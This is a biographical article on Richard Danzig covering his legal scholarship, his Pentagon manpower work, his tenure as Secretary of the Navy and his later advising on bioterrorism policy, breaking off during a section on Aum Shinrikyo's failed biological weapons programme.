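# Richard Danzig: lawyer, Secretary of the Navy and national security strategist

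## Education, law and military manpower, 1944–1993

Richard Danzig, born in New York City on 8 September 1944, is an American lawyer and adviser on national security. He taught contract law from 1972 to 1977, worked on military personnel policy at the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981 and then practised at a Washington law firm until 1993. Under President Bill Clinton he was Under Secretary of the Navy from 1993 to 1997 and Secretary of the Navy from November 1998 to January 2001. Since then he has mostly worked as an adviser, including to Barack Obama during the 2008 presidential campaign, and written about bioterrorism, cyber security and artificial intelligence.

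Civilians run the American armed services. The president is commander-in-chief, a civilian Secretary of Defense works under the president, and a civilian heads each military department under the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of the Navy heads the Department of the Navy, which contains the Navy and the Marine Corps, and the Under Secretary is the deputy. They recruit, train, equip and pay the force that commanders use, but do not direct ships in battle. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, answers to the Secretary of the Navy.

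The personnel side of that work changed in 1973, when the government stopped drafting young men. The military has been all-volunteer since then, so the services have had to attract recruits, pay them something close to what they could earn elsewhere, and persuade trained members to stay.

### Reed, Oxford and Yale

Danzig graduated in 1965 from Reed College in Oregon, where he wrote a thesis on political revolutions, according to Ferguson's *Starboard Memories* (2025), a profile the college published. He went to Magdalen College, Oxford, on a Rhodes scholarship. The career sheet in Genieys's *fiche sociographique*, part of a French research project on American policy elites, dates his BPhil there to 1967 and his DPhil, Oxford's doctorate, to 1968.

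His doctoral subject was British reform in India. In August 1917 Edwin Montagu, the British minister responsible for India, told the House of Commons that the government intended to develop self-governing institutions there gradually. The reforms that followed were named after Montagu and the viceroy, Lord Chelmsford. Danzig examined the statement in *The Announcement of August 20th, 1917*, which The Journal of Asian Studies published in November 1968. He thought Montagu's statement did more than any other event to signal the breakup of the empire, because it offered a non-white territory the goal that Canada and Australia had already reached.

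In another article, *The Many-Layered Cake* (1969), Danzig mentioned his Oxford thesis on how the reforms evolved and discussed the problem of explaining them. He observed that reformers tend to describe their work as a concerted whole, while historians are drawn to the quarrels. He thought it rather inaccurate to tell the Indian story as a contest between an ambitious Montagu and a self-effacing Chelmsford. He was also wary of portraying the two men as enlightened reformers fighting backward provincial governors. He worked largely from cabinet and India Office papers that Britain had opened only in the previous three years.

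He then went to Yale Law School, graduated in 1971 and clerked for US Supreme Court Justice Byron White for a year. From 1969 he was also a consultant to the New York City–RAND Institute, a joint venture in which the RAND Corporation studied the city's problems. Peter Szanton, later his co-author, headed the institute at the time.

### Contract law and the capacity of courts

Danzig became an assistant professor of law at Stanford in 1972 and an associate professor in 1975. He held a fellowship at Harvard for the last two years of his academic career. His best-known scholarship from this period is about an English case that almost every American law student reads.

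In May 1853 the crankshaft of a mill at Gloucester broke. The owners, the Hadleys, had to send it to the makers in Greenwich as a pattern for a new one, and gave it to the carriers Pickford & Co. Pickford delivered it five days late through neglect, and the mill stood idle in the meantime. The Hadleys, who had paid £2 4s for the carriage, sued the firm and its managing director, Joseph Baxendale, for £300 in lost profits. A jury awarded them £25 on top of what the defendants had already paid into court.

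The Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial in 1854 and laid down a rule for damages. A party who breaks a contract owes the losses that arise from the breach in the usual course of things, and any further losses that both sides could reasonably have contemplated when they made the contract. That party therefore owes an unusual loss only if it knew of the special circumstances that made the loss likely. The court reasoned that a late shaft does not usually stop a mill, since a miller might keep a spare, and that the Hadleys had not told Pickford that their mill had stopped.

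Danzig's article, *Hadley v. Baxendale: A Study in the Industrialization of the Law* (1975), placed the case's rule on damages in the context of an industrialising economy and the small court system that had to serve it. Faust's *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1994) summarises the central step in the argument. Parliament had rebuilt the county courts in 1846 to take work off the Superior Courts, and they could hear claims of up to £50. A rule that made damages smaller and more predictable would tend to bring claims under that limit. Danzig argued that the rule thus shielded the higher courts from part of a workload that might otherwise have overwhelmed them.

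Faust credits Danzig with taking seriously a fact that almost everyone else had ignored, that Pickford was a common carrier. The judges had justified requiring notice by saying that a party who knows of a special risk can negotiate special terms. But a common carrier had to accept the goods people brought to it, on ordinary terms if the sender insisted, so this reasoning did not fit the case before the court. The rule may therefore have an explanation that the opinion does not give.

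Faust disagreed with Danzig's explanation. Disputes over knock-on losses such as the mill's profits were probably few, so moving them would have relieved the higher courts very little. The rule was also too vague to convince a hopeful plaintiff that he could never win more than £50. Parliament also had more direct ways to discourage small claims. From 1850, a plaintiff who brought a contract claim in the Superior Courts and recovered £20 or less could not recover his costs. Faust preferred a nearly opposite explanation, that the judges wanted to control unpredictable juries partly to win back merchants who had turned to private arbitration.

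Lloyd and Chase (2016), in *Recovery of Damages for Lost Profits*, challenge both explanations, calling it a myth that juries had unrestricted discretion over damages before 1854 and that new industries needed the rule for protection. They point out that New York courts had taken the same rule from French law years earlier. Danzig's more modest claim, that the rule affected the English courts' workload, could still be true, but his account of what the judges were trying to do looks doubtful.

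Danzig widened the inquiry in a 1978 book, *The Capability Problem in Contract Law*. In it he examined whether courts can establish what happened between two parties, and whether their decisions then have the results that readers of the opinions assume. He researched the background to well-known opinions through interviews, newspapers and court records. The description of the second edition (Watson and Danzig, 2004) lists among its themes that facts are hard to ascertain, that litigation narrows and distorts experience, and that the quality of a party's lawyer affects what a court finds. In the mill case, for example, according to the trial report, the Hadleys' employee told Pickford's clerk in Gloucester that the mill had stopped. Faust found substantial evidence for that version and none for the judges' version. If he is right, the most famous rule in the law of contract damages rests on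 a mistake about what the clerk was told.

### The Pentagon and the young volunteer force

In 1977 Danzig joined the Carter administration as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. By 1979 he was principal deputy, the second-ranking official in the office for manpower, reserve affairs and logistics. The office worked for the Secretary of Defense on personnel policy across all the services. It could propose and coordinate policy, but it commanded no troops and could not set military pay, which requires an act of Congress.

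The volunteer force was four years old and still shaped by the draft. Danzig later told Ferguson that "the whole system was built on the notion that labor was largely free". People came in, accepted low pay for two or three years and left. As Secretary of the Navy, he would call this way of thinking the psychology of conscription and campaign against it. DeBode (1987), in *National Service*, a thesis by a Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School, notes that junior enlisted men received no pay rise between 1952 and 1964. He also cites a Defense Department study that attributed three-quarters of the added cost of the volunteer force to raises for the most junior people. According to the study, fairness would have required those raises even under a draft.

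A Carter-era article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that some military leaders had missed recruiting goals, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown and other senior officials maintained that the system was working in peacetime. The pool of recruits was also about to shrink. According to DeBode, the number of men aged 17 to 21 would fall from about 10.8 million in 1980 to 9.0 million in 1990. The Cato Institute's *Can Conscription Work* quotes one assessment that the force was "in trouble now" and would get worse during the 1980s. The force did not get worse, at least at first, and by 1986 Danzig acknowledged that the services were recruiting more than enough well-educated people.

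A volunteer force can fill its ranks in peacetime and still be unable to expand quickly in wartime. According to a Pentagon study from the late 1970s, the country could not mobilise fast without a working draft system. The administration pressed for registration, and in 1980 President Carter revived it for young men without reviving the draft. Danzig worked on a closely related problem. According to the biographical notice for his *2013 Philip A. Crowl Memorial Lecture*, he contributed particularly to the Defense Department's ability to mobilise people and materiel for deployment abroad, though the notice doesn't specify how much that ability improved. The department gave him its highest civilian award in 1981.

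After Carter's defeat he became a partner in the Washington office of Latham & Watkins, where he defended people accused of white-collar crime, handled civil litigation and corporate work, and headed the firm's Japan practice. He also did unpaid human rights work, which won him an award in 1991. He continued to work on military personnel questions as a member of a National Research Council committee from 1983 to 1991, by Genieys's dates.

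### National service

In 1986 Danzig and Szanton published *National Service: What Would It Mean?* National service is the idea that young people should spend a year or two on work of public value, in uniform or in hospitals, schools and parks. Polls showed that the public supported the idea, as did politicians, though the politicians usually didn't say how it would operate. Danzig and Szanton worked out four versions in detail and asked what each would achieve. They estimated that there was useful work for almost 3.5 million participants.

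Doug Bandow of the Cato Institute, an opponent, gives the fullest short account of their verdicts in Reason's *Youth and the State*. They thought a programme run by high schools as part of the curriculum was unlikely to achieve much but deserved a trial. They disliked a draft-based scheme, which would cost too much and draw especially qualified men out of the military. They thought a voluntary federal programme would probably never grow large enough to make a substantial difference. Universal service might broaden people's outlook and bind the country together, but many participants might get little from it and the costs would be heavy. They concluded that the government should consider it "only after intermediate steps had been tried, and succeeded".

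DeBode estimated the cost of a version of their plan that used a tax to get people to serve. People would pay a 5 per cent surtax on their income tax bills until they had completed their service. Participants would receive two-thirds of the minimum wage while serving and the remaining third at the end. DeBode assumed that everybody eligible, about 3.2 million people, would serve to avoid the tax. That seems generous, because someone who owed $3,000 a year in income tax would have paid only an extra $150.

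Bandow objected on principle that compulsory compassion is a contradiction and that the authors never weighed the loss of liberty. His economic objection is harder to set aside, because it resembles the complaint that Danzig made about the draft. The young are not a free resource, and a year that a future dentist spends cleaning bedpans has a price even if no budget shows it. DeBode tried to put a figure on that price. He compared lifetime earnings with and without two years of service, counted the work experience that participants would miss, and discounted future income at 10 per cent a year. The loss per person came to

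2.31 × (average annual wage at 18) − 1.92 × (annual service wage).

Participants whose service wage equalled the ordinary wage would still lose about 0.4 of a year's pay, because they would re-enter the labour market two years behind. Earlier cost estimates had left out this loss, and DeBode concluded that they might be several billion dollars too low.

Biographies of Danzig credit the book with helping to shape the civilian service programmes that the United States later created. The book was part of the debate over national service, since DeBode took its plan as one of three representative models. But the debate was older than the book, with a national service bill before the House in 1979, and later bills and laws differed from its plan. The Citizens Corps bill of 1989 would have made most federal student aid conditional on service. Phillips (1989) attacked the bill in *The Citizens Corps*,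 written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. AmeriCorps, which Congress created in 1993, is voluntary and rewards service with money for education.

Danzig and Szanton had doubted that a voluntary programme could matter much and, according to DeBode, thought educational benefits would be ineffective. AmeriCorps is closer in design to a proposal by Donald Eberly, a long-standing campaigner for voluntary service, who wanted a year of education for each year served and a gradual start. Danzig and Szanton's advice to experiment before expanding fits what Congress did, though Eberly gave much the same advice. Clinton signed the AmeriCorps law in September 1993, and two months later Danzig took office as Under Secretary of the Navy.

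## Running the Navy Department, 1993–2001

Danzig was Under Secretary from November 1993 to May 1997, serving as deputy to Secretary of the Navy John Dalton. He worked to recruit more minority officers and pressed for troops to receive the anthrax vaccine. In a 1999 speech, reproduced in the Naval Submarine League's *SECNAV Address to the Submarine Community*, he recalled that minority recruitment had been significantly lower when he began. A Marine Corps advertisement showing a white knight capturing a chess piece brought in plenty of enquiries, but Danzig did not think it a good way to recruit black men.

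He then spent about eighteen months as a travelling fellow and consultant before Clinton nominated him as Secretary. Navy Secretaries have considerable influence over the department but the final say over only some of its business. They draw up a budget request, which the Secretary of Defense and the president can alter and Congress can rewrite. They can change personnel rules not set by statute. They also recommend officers for senior rank, but the president nominates those officers and the Senate confirms them. Danzig was Secretary for just over two years, and he had been in office for less than ninety days when he defended his first budget in February 1999.

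### The psychology of conscription

Danzig's main complaint as Secretary was that the psychology of conscription had persisted after the draft ended. Managers who think of labour as free have little reason to save a sailor's time. They can assign sailors chores that better equipment would eliminate, or leave them idle while they wait for a place in a training school.

In his *Oral Remarks of the Honorable Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy* (1999), Danzig told the Senate Armed Services Committee that some service members lost weeks or months waiting for schools and assignments, while others were given jobs that did not use their training. Those on ships worked sixty-hour weeks, often without the time or equipment to do the work well. Unlike conscripts, they could respond by leaving when their enlistment ended. When they left, the Navy lost the training it had paid for, and the remaining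 crew had more work to do.

Danzig found that the same habits left experienced petty officers painting and cleaning bilges on submarines, because submarine crews include very few junior sailors. Only about 31 per cent of the submarine force's junior officers were staying, while he wanted three in eight to become heads of department.

Danzig supported higher pay and argued that it would cost less than replacing the people who left. But he thought that once pay was adequate, working conditions affected morale and retention more than further small raises did, which is why so many of his remedies concerned doors, paint and spare parts.

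Under its Smart Work programme, the Navy bought better scraping and painting equipment and watertight doors that needed less maintenance, and hired civilian teams to paint ships. A companion programme, Smart Ship, used automation to reduce the work of running a vessel. In *21st Century Seapower Vision Overview and Maritime Implications of 21st Century Threats* (1999), Danzig told a Senate subcommittee that the budget would fund Smart Ship on all 27 cruisers and 26 of 32 destroyers.

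He and Admiral Jay Johnson, the Chief of Naval Operations, also changed how the Navy assigned people. They planned to:

- use civilians instead of sailors for much of the shipyard work on aircraft carriers in overhaul;
- let capable sailors stay past the usual limit for their rank if they accepted sea or overseas duty;
- send students who were waiting for a course to their eventual unit for up to 20 weeks;
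- send untrained recruits to the fleet for 15 to 21 months, with a guaranteed place at a training school afterwards.

Johnson cut inspections between deployments by a quarter. A review of pilot training was shortening the course by more than a year. The Navy College Program gave sailors college credit for their Navy training, enough to take a typical recruit halfway to a two-year degree during a first enlistment.

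### Results and their causes

In February 1999 Danzig told the Senate that the Navy had 22,000 unfilled jobs across the whole service. He and Johnson planned to fill 15,000 of them over three years. A year later, in his *Statement of the Honorable Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy* (2000), he reported that unfilled jobs at sea had fallen from 18,000 to fewer than 10,000. Battle groups were deploying with about 93 per cent of their people, up from about 88 per cent two years earlier. Both the Navy and the Marine Corps had met their recruiting goals for 1999.

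These figures are Danzig's own, and he presented them to a committee he was asking for money, but he was frank about what remained wrong. Reenlistment had improved but was still below the Navy's goals. He called 10,000 unfilled billets "ten thousand too many" and wanted almost none within a year. He had made the least progress on bases and buildings, where the repair backlog was still growing.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from his management. The administration had asked for a 4.4 per cent pay rise and Congress approved 4.8 per cent, the largest in a generation, along with better housing allowances and retirement terms. Anyone who decided to stay in 1999 was responding to more money as well as to Smart Work. The Navy had also just finished shrinking from about 600,000 active-duty sailors at the end of the Cold War to about 370,000, which may have made staffing easier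 to plan.

Some of the reduction in sailors' maintenance work began before Danzig became Secretary. MarineLink's *The U.S. Navy*, an article on shipboard maintenance, credits a programme dating from October 1996 with cutting sailors' planned maintenance work on surface ships by more than 35 per cent. Danzig was Under Secretary at the time, but the programme grew out of an earlier trial on a single cruiser. His claim to have changed how the Navy filled jobs at sea is plausible, since he and Johnson had set out specific measures to do this. The evidence does not separate the effect of those measures from that of the pay rise.

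### The DD-21 destroyer

Danzig wanted the next class of destroyer, then known as DD-21, to have these labour savings built in from the start. The ship was also central to his view of the Navy's future. He expected most important conflicts to happen near coasts, and DD-21 would carry large guns and precision weapons to support forces ashore.

In January 2000 Danzig announced that the DD-21 destroyer would have electric drive. On a conventional destroyer, engines turn the propellers through reduction gears and long shafts, while separate generators make electricity. On DD-21, a single system would power everything, including propulsion. According to the Department of Defense's *Integrated Power Systems, Electric Drive Selected for New Navy Destroyers (DD 21)* (2000), this would make the ship quieter, free up space inside and leave more electricity for future weapons. The crew would number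 about a hundred, and everyone would have a stateroom, according to a July 2000 notice in the Federation of American Scientists archive.

Danzig put more money into developing the DD-21 and delayed its start by a year, from 2004 to 2005. He acknowledged that the delay cut two ships from the Navy's multi-year plan, leaving 39, and that the plan was already too small to maintain the fleet's size. In October 2000 Congress still expected the Navy to build 32 DD-21s.

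The Navy built three of the destroyers, which became the Zumwalt class after a redesign. It bought them in the 2007–2009 budgets and plans no more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs* (2025). 19FortyFive, a defence commentary site, attributes the cut to costs of more than $7 billion a ship. The Navy went back to buying the older Arleigh Burke class.

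The Navy is now giving the three ships a different role, fitting them with hypersonic missiles for use against distant, heavily defended targets. *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, puts the work 24 months behind schedule and describes the ships' unique radar, combat and network systems as costly to maintain. Development and spare parts cost more per ship than they would have in a class of 32. Danzig shares responsibility for the failure with his successors, who redesigned the ship and decided how many to buy. He had backed a design that depended on many new systems working in the same hull at an affordable price.

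### The Navy-Marine Corps Intranet

His other large technology project was on land. The department had more than 200 significant computer networks, which different commands had built separately. Danzig wanted to replace them with a single private network that a contractor would own and operate. Orr (2000) quotes him in *EDS wins contract to build, run Navy intranet* as saying that the Navy should buy the service "like we do our electricity". He expected one network to be cheaper to update and easier to defend, because security staff would have only one system to watch.

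Congress was less convinced, and in February 2000 Representative Herbert Bateman asked Danzig to delay the purchase because the Navy had not made a business case for it. In May the House Armed Services Committee complained that a project costing billions did not appear in the 2000 or 2001 budget. Kellner (2000) reports in *The Navy gets its intranet project back on track* that the Navy then paid consultants $2 million for a business case and that the award slipped from June to October. Electronic Data Systems (EDS) won the contract, which Kellner values at $6.9 billion.

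The contract went badly for both sides. Channel Insider's *Navy Marine Corps' Intranet at Half-Speed* describes a conversion of nearly 350,000 computers that had slipped to at least 2005 and had lost EDS a net $1 billion. GAO's *Information Technology* (2006) found that the network had met 3 of 20 performance targets after the Navy had spent about $3.7 billion. About 74 per cent of ordinary users counted as satisfied, against a target of 85 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 3, commanders gave the network an average of 0.8 and network operators 0.3. Staff at shipyards and air depots told the auditors that they still needed their old systems for daily work.

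The Navy replied that the intranet was a strategic success and that the auditors had misread some of the data. It had trouble proving this because it never used the plan it had drawn up in 2000 for measuring progress. Danzig had left by the time the Navy neglected that plan, but the case for the project was already weak while he was Secretary, and Congress had pointed this out before he signed the contract.

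The Navy kept the single network but moved away from having a contractor own it. Federal News Network's *Navy's legacy NMCI network to get another contract extension* (2014) described a move to a government-owned structure. Another company, Leidos, later took over the operation, and the Navy was still ordering services for the intranet in March 2026.

### Women on submarines

In June 1999 Danzig gave a speech to the Naval Submarine League, an association of submariners and their supporters. He praised the submariners' record at length and then told the myth of Narcissus, who died because he could not stop looking at his own reflection. He suggested that the submarine force was in danger of admiring itself in the same way. His last and most sensitive example was that the force remained "a white male preserve".

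The Navy had opened surface warships to women in 1993 but still barred them from submarines. Minorities were scarce in the submarine force, where they made up 8 per cent of enlisted sailors and their share of officers was about half their share in the rest of the Navy.

Danzig argued that the submarine force needed women and minorities to keep its political support, though he said it had done splendidly without them and could continue to do so. Women were gaining power in Congress, he said, and the country's minorities would together be a majority by 2050. A force that looked less and less like the country would find it harder to recruit, to get money and to keep public sympathy after an accident. He said the Navy had to start early because it was already recruiting the people who would be its admirals in thirty years.

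The practical objections to women serving on submarines were serious. For the New York Times's *New Debate on Submarine Duty for Women*, Myers (1999) visited the attack submarine Oklahoma City, which carried a crew of 145 in a hull designed for 108. The most junior men shared bunks in shifts, and crew members had to turn sideways to pass each other. One senior officer told Myers that extra bunks would mean giving up something else, such as weapons, and that a larger submarine would be slower and less manoeuvrable. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is there room on submarines for women?* quotes a submariner's wife who worried that a boat might give away its position to put a pregnant sailor ashore.

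Admiral Johnson rejected the idea almost at once, saying "I do not intend to change." According to Myers, Danzig then retreated, while his aides maintained that he had only wanted to start a debate. The speech partly supports their claim. Danzig had said that change should come "not today, not this year", and when an audience member asked whether he supported women on submarines, he replied that the Navy needed to work out whether and how it could be done.

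In 2000 a Pentagon advisory committee recommended starting with women officers on the large Ohio-class ballistic-missile submarines. This answered much of the objection about space, but Danzig said he was still "taking no position one way or the other" because taking one would chill the discussion, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Navy May Consider Lifting Female Submarine Ban*. Johnson's position had not changed either. Representative Roscoe Bartlett proposed an amendment to delay any change until lawmakers had time to review it.

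The ban ended in 2010, after another Secretary of the Navy, Ray Mabus, pushed for the change and the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Gary Roughead, supported him. In *Academy Women to Become First Female Submariners*, Daniel (2010) describes a plan much like the committee's. Women officers would go first to ballistic-missile and guided-missile submarines, which needed no modification, and enlisted women would follow. The Navy would deal with the smaller attack submarines later.

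Danzig had identified the issue more than ten years early, but he did not change the policy. Admiral Johnson answered to him, so Danzig could have overruled his refusal. He chose to avoid the fight that would have caused with the submarine force and probably with Congress.

### Vieques

Another dispute began in April 1999, when a Marine Corps jet on a training flight missed its target and killed David Sanes Rodríguez, a civilian guard on the Puerto Rican island of Vieques. The Navy had used the island for bombing practice for decades. Protesters occupied the range for about a year, while Danzig and the service chiefs said it was needed to prepare forces to deploy. In January 2000 Clinton and Puerto Rico's governor agreed that the Navy could resume training with dummy bombs until residents voted on the range's future. President George W. Bush decided in 2001 that the Navy would leave, and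 it did in May 2003.

### Accountability for the USS Cole

On 12 October 2000, suicide bombers brought a boat full of explosives alongside the destroyer USS Cole as it refuelled in Aden, Yemen, and blew a hole in the ship's hull. The attack killed 17 sailors and wounded 39. Danzig set up a task force on protecting ships against terrorism, and the Navy began investigating what the captain, Commander Kirk Lippold, and his crew had done.

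The investigating officer faulted them for not following required security procedures, but the Navy did not treat that finding as enough for punishment. According to the Department of Defense's *Navy Announces Results of its Investigation on USS Cole* (2001), the Navy instead asked whether the captain's decisions had been reasonable and within the range of performance it expected of its commanders, and whether the measures he omitted would have deterred or defeated the attack.

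Admiral Robert Natter, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, decided that Lippold had acted reasonably given what he knew. He also concluded that the crew would not have stopped the bombers even if it had perfectly carried out every measure required at the ship's alert level. Danzig and Admiral Vern Clark, who had succeeded Johnson, agreed. They announced on 19 January 2001, the day before the administration left office, that nobody on the ship would face punishment.

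Danzig and Clark put more weight on failures above the captain's level. Clark said that Lippold had lacked the intelligence, training, equipment and local security he needed. Danzig thought that port security at Aden, which the captain did not control, had been inadequate. He also said that the department's leaders could not "avoid our own responsibility for what the terrorists achieved". William Cohen, the Secretary of Defense, supported the decision but was slightly less certain that full security measures would have failed. *Cohen Absolves USS Cole Skipper, Crew* (Gilmore, 2001) quotes him as saying that they "probably could not have prevented the attack".

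The matter came up again in 2002, when a board selected Lippold for promotion to captain. Clark and the new Secretary of the Navy, Gordon England, approved. The Senate Armed Services Committee blocked the nomination, according to the Honolulu Advertiser, and a second attempt did not get past the White House. Lippold's name stayed on the promotion list until August 2006, when Donald Winter, by then Secretary of the Navy, removed it. Winter's reason, Reuters reported, was that Lippold's actions before the attack had not met the high standard he expected of commanding officers.

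Winter based his decision on the same investigation that Danzig had reviewed. He could refuse the promotion without reopening the question of punishment, since an officer may do nothing punishable and still not be the best candidate for higher rank. But Danzig had accepted that Lippold's decisions were reasonable, while Winter found that they fell short. If Natter was right that no security measure would have worked, Winter's decision penalised Lippold for omissions that made no difference to the outcome. The best argument for Winter is that a commander should take the required precautions whether or not they turn out to matter, because he cannot know in advance which attack will come.

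Lippold accepted that he was accountable for his ship. In a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he pointed out that the investigation had also found his entire chain of command had done too little to anticipate the threat. The father of one of the dead sailors called Lippold a "fall guy", according to The Week's *Promotion denied*. Danzig and Clark had accepted shared responsibility in 2001, but Clark remained Chief of Naval Operations until 2005, while Lippold's career stalled.

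### The USS Richard J. Danzig

In May 2024 the Navy named a future destroyer, DDG 143, after Danzig. The U.S. Navy's *SECNAV Del Toro Names Two Future Guided Missile Destroyers* (2024) lists his campaign against the "conscript mentality" first among four themes of his time as Secretary. The ship will be an Arleigh Burke, the class the Navy once expected the Zumwalts to succeed. The Ingalls shipyard in Mississippi will build it, and according to Ferguson, construction will begin in 2027.

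## Advising on bioterrorism and the anthrax drug dispute

After January 2001 Danzig worked as an outside adviser to the government and never again ran a department. Outside advisers cannot give orders or spend public money. Some of their work is paid consulting, which includes writing papers, running seminars and briefing officials in private. The rest is on advisory boards, where panels of outsiders answer officials' questions, often in confidence. The Defense Policy Board, for example, gives the Secretary of Defense independent opinions on tasks set by the Pentagon's leaders, according to *Michèle Flournoy and Richard Fontaine Named to Defense Policy Board* (Fontaine, 2021). Advisers can hold other jobs, so Danzig had to declare his outside positions every year on a confidential form.

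His main posts were:

- consultant to the Pentagon on biological threats from early 2002, and later to the Department of Homeland Security;
- adviser to Barack Obama on national security and bioterrorism during the presidential campaign of 2007–08;
- member of the Defense Policy Board and the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, both of which he joined after Obama's election;
- chair of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, from 2009 to 2013;
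- member of the Homeland Security Advisory Council until July 2018.

The National Academy of Public Administration's *Richard Danzig* also lists him as a consultant to IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, and as vice chair of RAND's trustees. Some biographies still call him the chair of CNAS. He succeeded William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, in that role. CNAS (2013) announced that Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy would replace him, though he stayed on the board. Flournoy was chair in December 2021.

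Danzig resigned from the Homeland Security Advisory Council in July 2018 with former congresswoman Elizabeth Holtzman and two former officials, David Martin and Matthew Olsen. That year the Trump administration had separated about 2,500 children from their migrant parents at the border without consulting the council. Foran and Kopan report in *Homeland Security Advisory Council members resign over immigration policy* that the four no longer wished to be associated with the administration's immigration policies. The USC Shoah Foundation's *Former congresswoman who expelled Nazis, gave testimony to Institute quits Homeland Security* quotes them as writing that, if asked, they would have called the separations "morally repugnant, counter-productive and ill-considered".

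### Anthrax vaccine for the troops

Danzig became interested in biological weapons while he was Under Secretary of the Navy. The Pentagon was most worried about anthrax, a bacterial disease that is often fatal when inhaled and for which a vaccine already existed. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he recalled urging the Pentagon's Joint Staff to vaccinate some troops. Some officers objected that the vaccine had drawbacks and wanted to wait for one that would work against every biological threat. Danzig brought in Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, who told them that such a vaccine was a fantasy.

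Danzig remembers this as a success, and the policy did change as he wanted, though others were also pushing for it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Up in the Air About Anthrax* traces the programme to a Defense Department directive of 1993, the year he took office. In December 1997, seven months after Danzig left that post, Secretary of Defense William Cohen announced that the services would vaccinate the whole force. The decision followed a three-year study, according to DVIDS's *Anthrax Vaccine First of Many Force Health Protection Measures*.

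The plan met more resistance than Pentagon health officials had expected, because some service members thought the shots were unsafe. Cohen and the service chiefs took the vaccine themselves. After a million shots, the department reported fewer bad reactions than with common childhood vaccines. The military still buys anthrax vaccine, and Emergent BioSolutions' *Emergent Annual Report 2025* records an order worth about $21.5 million for 2026.

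### Planning for repeated attacks

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and members of Congress. Eleven people developed inhaled anthrax and five of them died. Early the next year Danzig began holding invitation-only seminars for officials, with support from Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and money from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Willman (2013) reports in *Anthrax drug brings $334 million to Pentagon advisor's biotech firm* that Danzig would describe a series of attacks and ask each official in turn what he would do next. Philip Russell, a retired general who helped lead the Bush administration's biodefence work, said the seminars "created a consensus in the thinking about the threat".

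Danzig published the argument in August 2003 as *Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, a report for the National Defense University. Its central idea is what he called reload, the ability to attack again quickly. The 11 September hijackers could not do this because they had used up trained men willing to die and had lost surprise. Passengers on the fourth aircraft fought back, and the authorities grounded the airlines. A group with a biological weapon could hold some back and strike another city while the government was still working out what had happened in the first. Danzig therefore thought the anthrax letters had exposed a greater weakness than the hijackings, although they killed far fewer people.

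Danzig was concerned about "reload", the ability to attack repeatedly, because the terrorists who worried him most use violence to make a government change its policies. They succeed if citizens stop believing that the government can protect them. Repeated attacks could exhaust the country's capacity to respond while the attackers were still able to continue. He therefore wanted officials to plan for "a campaign, not just an attack".

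Danzig did not think officials were ready to plan for biological attacks. People who design warships and people who command them share a picture of how an enemy might hit a ship and what would protect it, but people working on biodefence had no such shared picture. Microbiologists, hospital managers, police officers and drug companies each recommended what they knew best, and funding depended on bureaucratic power. Danzig proposed that every federal agency plan around the same four cases: anthrax, smallpox, botulism, and foot-and-mouth disease among livestock. Officials could then judge any proposed purchase by how much it would help in each case. He recognised that the four cases might become dogma, so he wanted a committee of scientists and intelligence officers to review them at least twice a year.

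He also wanted a standing team of 50 to 100 experts whom the president could call on in a crisis. The team had to be large because a crisis might last a long time. During Britain's foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001, which lasted from February to August, a small group of managers had worn themselves out by working as if the emergency would be short.

His discussion of air detectors shows what he hoped to gain from working through cases. Suppose a detector samples a city's air once an hour, is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the city suffers one attack lasting five hours in a year. The detector will almost certainly notice the attack. But it will also make mistakes in the other 8,755 hours:

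8,755 × 0.01 ≈ 88 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in nineteen would be real. Soldiers can tolerate that, but a mayor who evacuated a city for 88 false alarms would soon start ignoring them. Danzig argued that the government was paying for detectors without having decided how to respond to an alarm.

### Vaccines, antibiotics and a third kind of drug

Danzig's recommendation on anthrax later caused him trouble. The country had two medical defences against the disease, a vaccine and antibiotics. The vaccine stock was only a few million doses, mostly for the military, and the vaccine took weeks to give protection. Antibiotics worked after exposure, but they might fail if terrorists used a resistant strain, which Danzig wrote was "quite easy" to develop.

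He recommended strengthening both defences and adding what he called a third response, drugs that act on anthrax in some other way. His three candidates were two non-antibiotic drugs that would attack the bacterium and an antitoxin, which neutralises the bacterium's poison. These drugs could help if antibiotics failed, or if doctors recognised the illness too late for antibiotics alone to work. He thought them worth having even at a high price and in small amounts, because an attacker would then have three defences to defeat. He compared this to the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines that together made it hard for an enemy to destroy America's nuclear forces. He wanted production of one such drug to begin as soon as possible.

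The government later bought drugs of this kind, but it did much less about the disorganisation he had described. In *Preparing for Catastrophic Bioterrorism* (2008), he called the national programme "an agglomeration of tactics presented as a strategy". He complained of gaps between federal agencies and between governments, and of a failure to involve the public. *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* (2009) still listed fragmentation as the first of four barriers to progress.

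### What Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggested

The reload argument assumes that a terrorist group can make an effective biological weapon. The best evidence on that question came from Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. Danzig led a multi-year project to find out why, and CNAS published the results in July 2011 as *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Yuki, Hough and colleagues. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row.

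They concluded that chemical weapons had been more accessible to the group than biological ones. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that at the launch Danzig attributed the difference to practical skill. He said a trained chemist can work largely from written instructions, whereas biological work needs "a hands-on feel" that comes from laboratory experience and that money could not replace.

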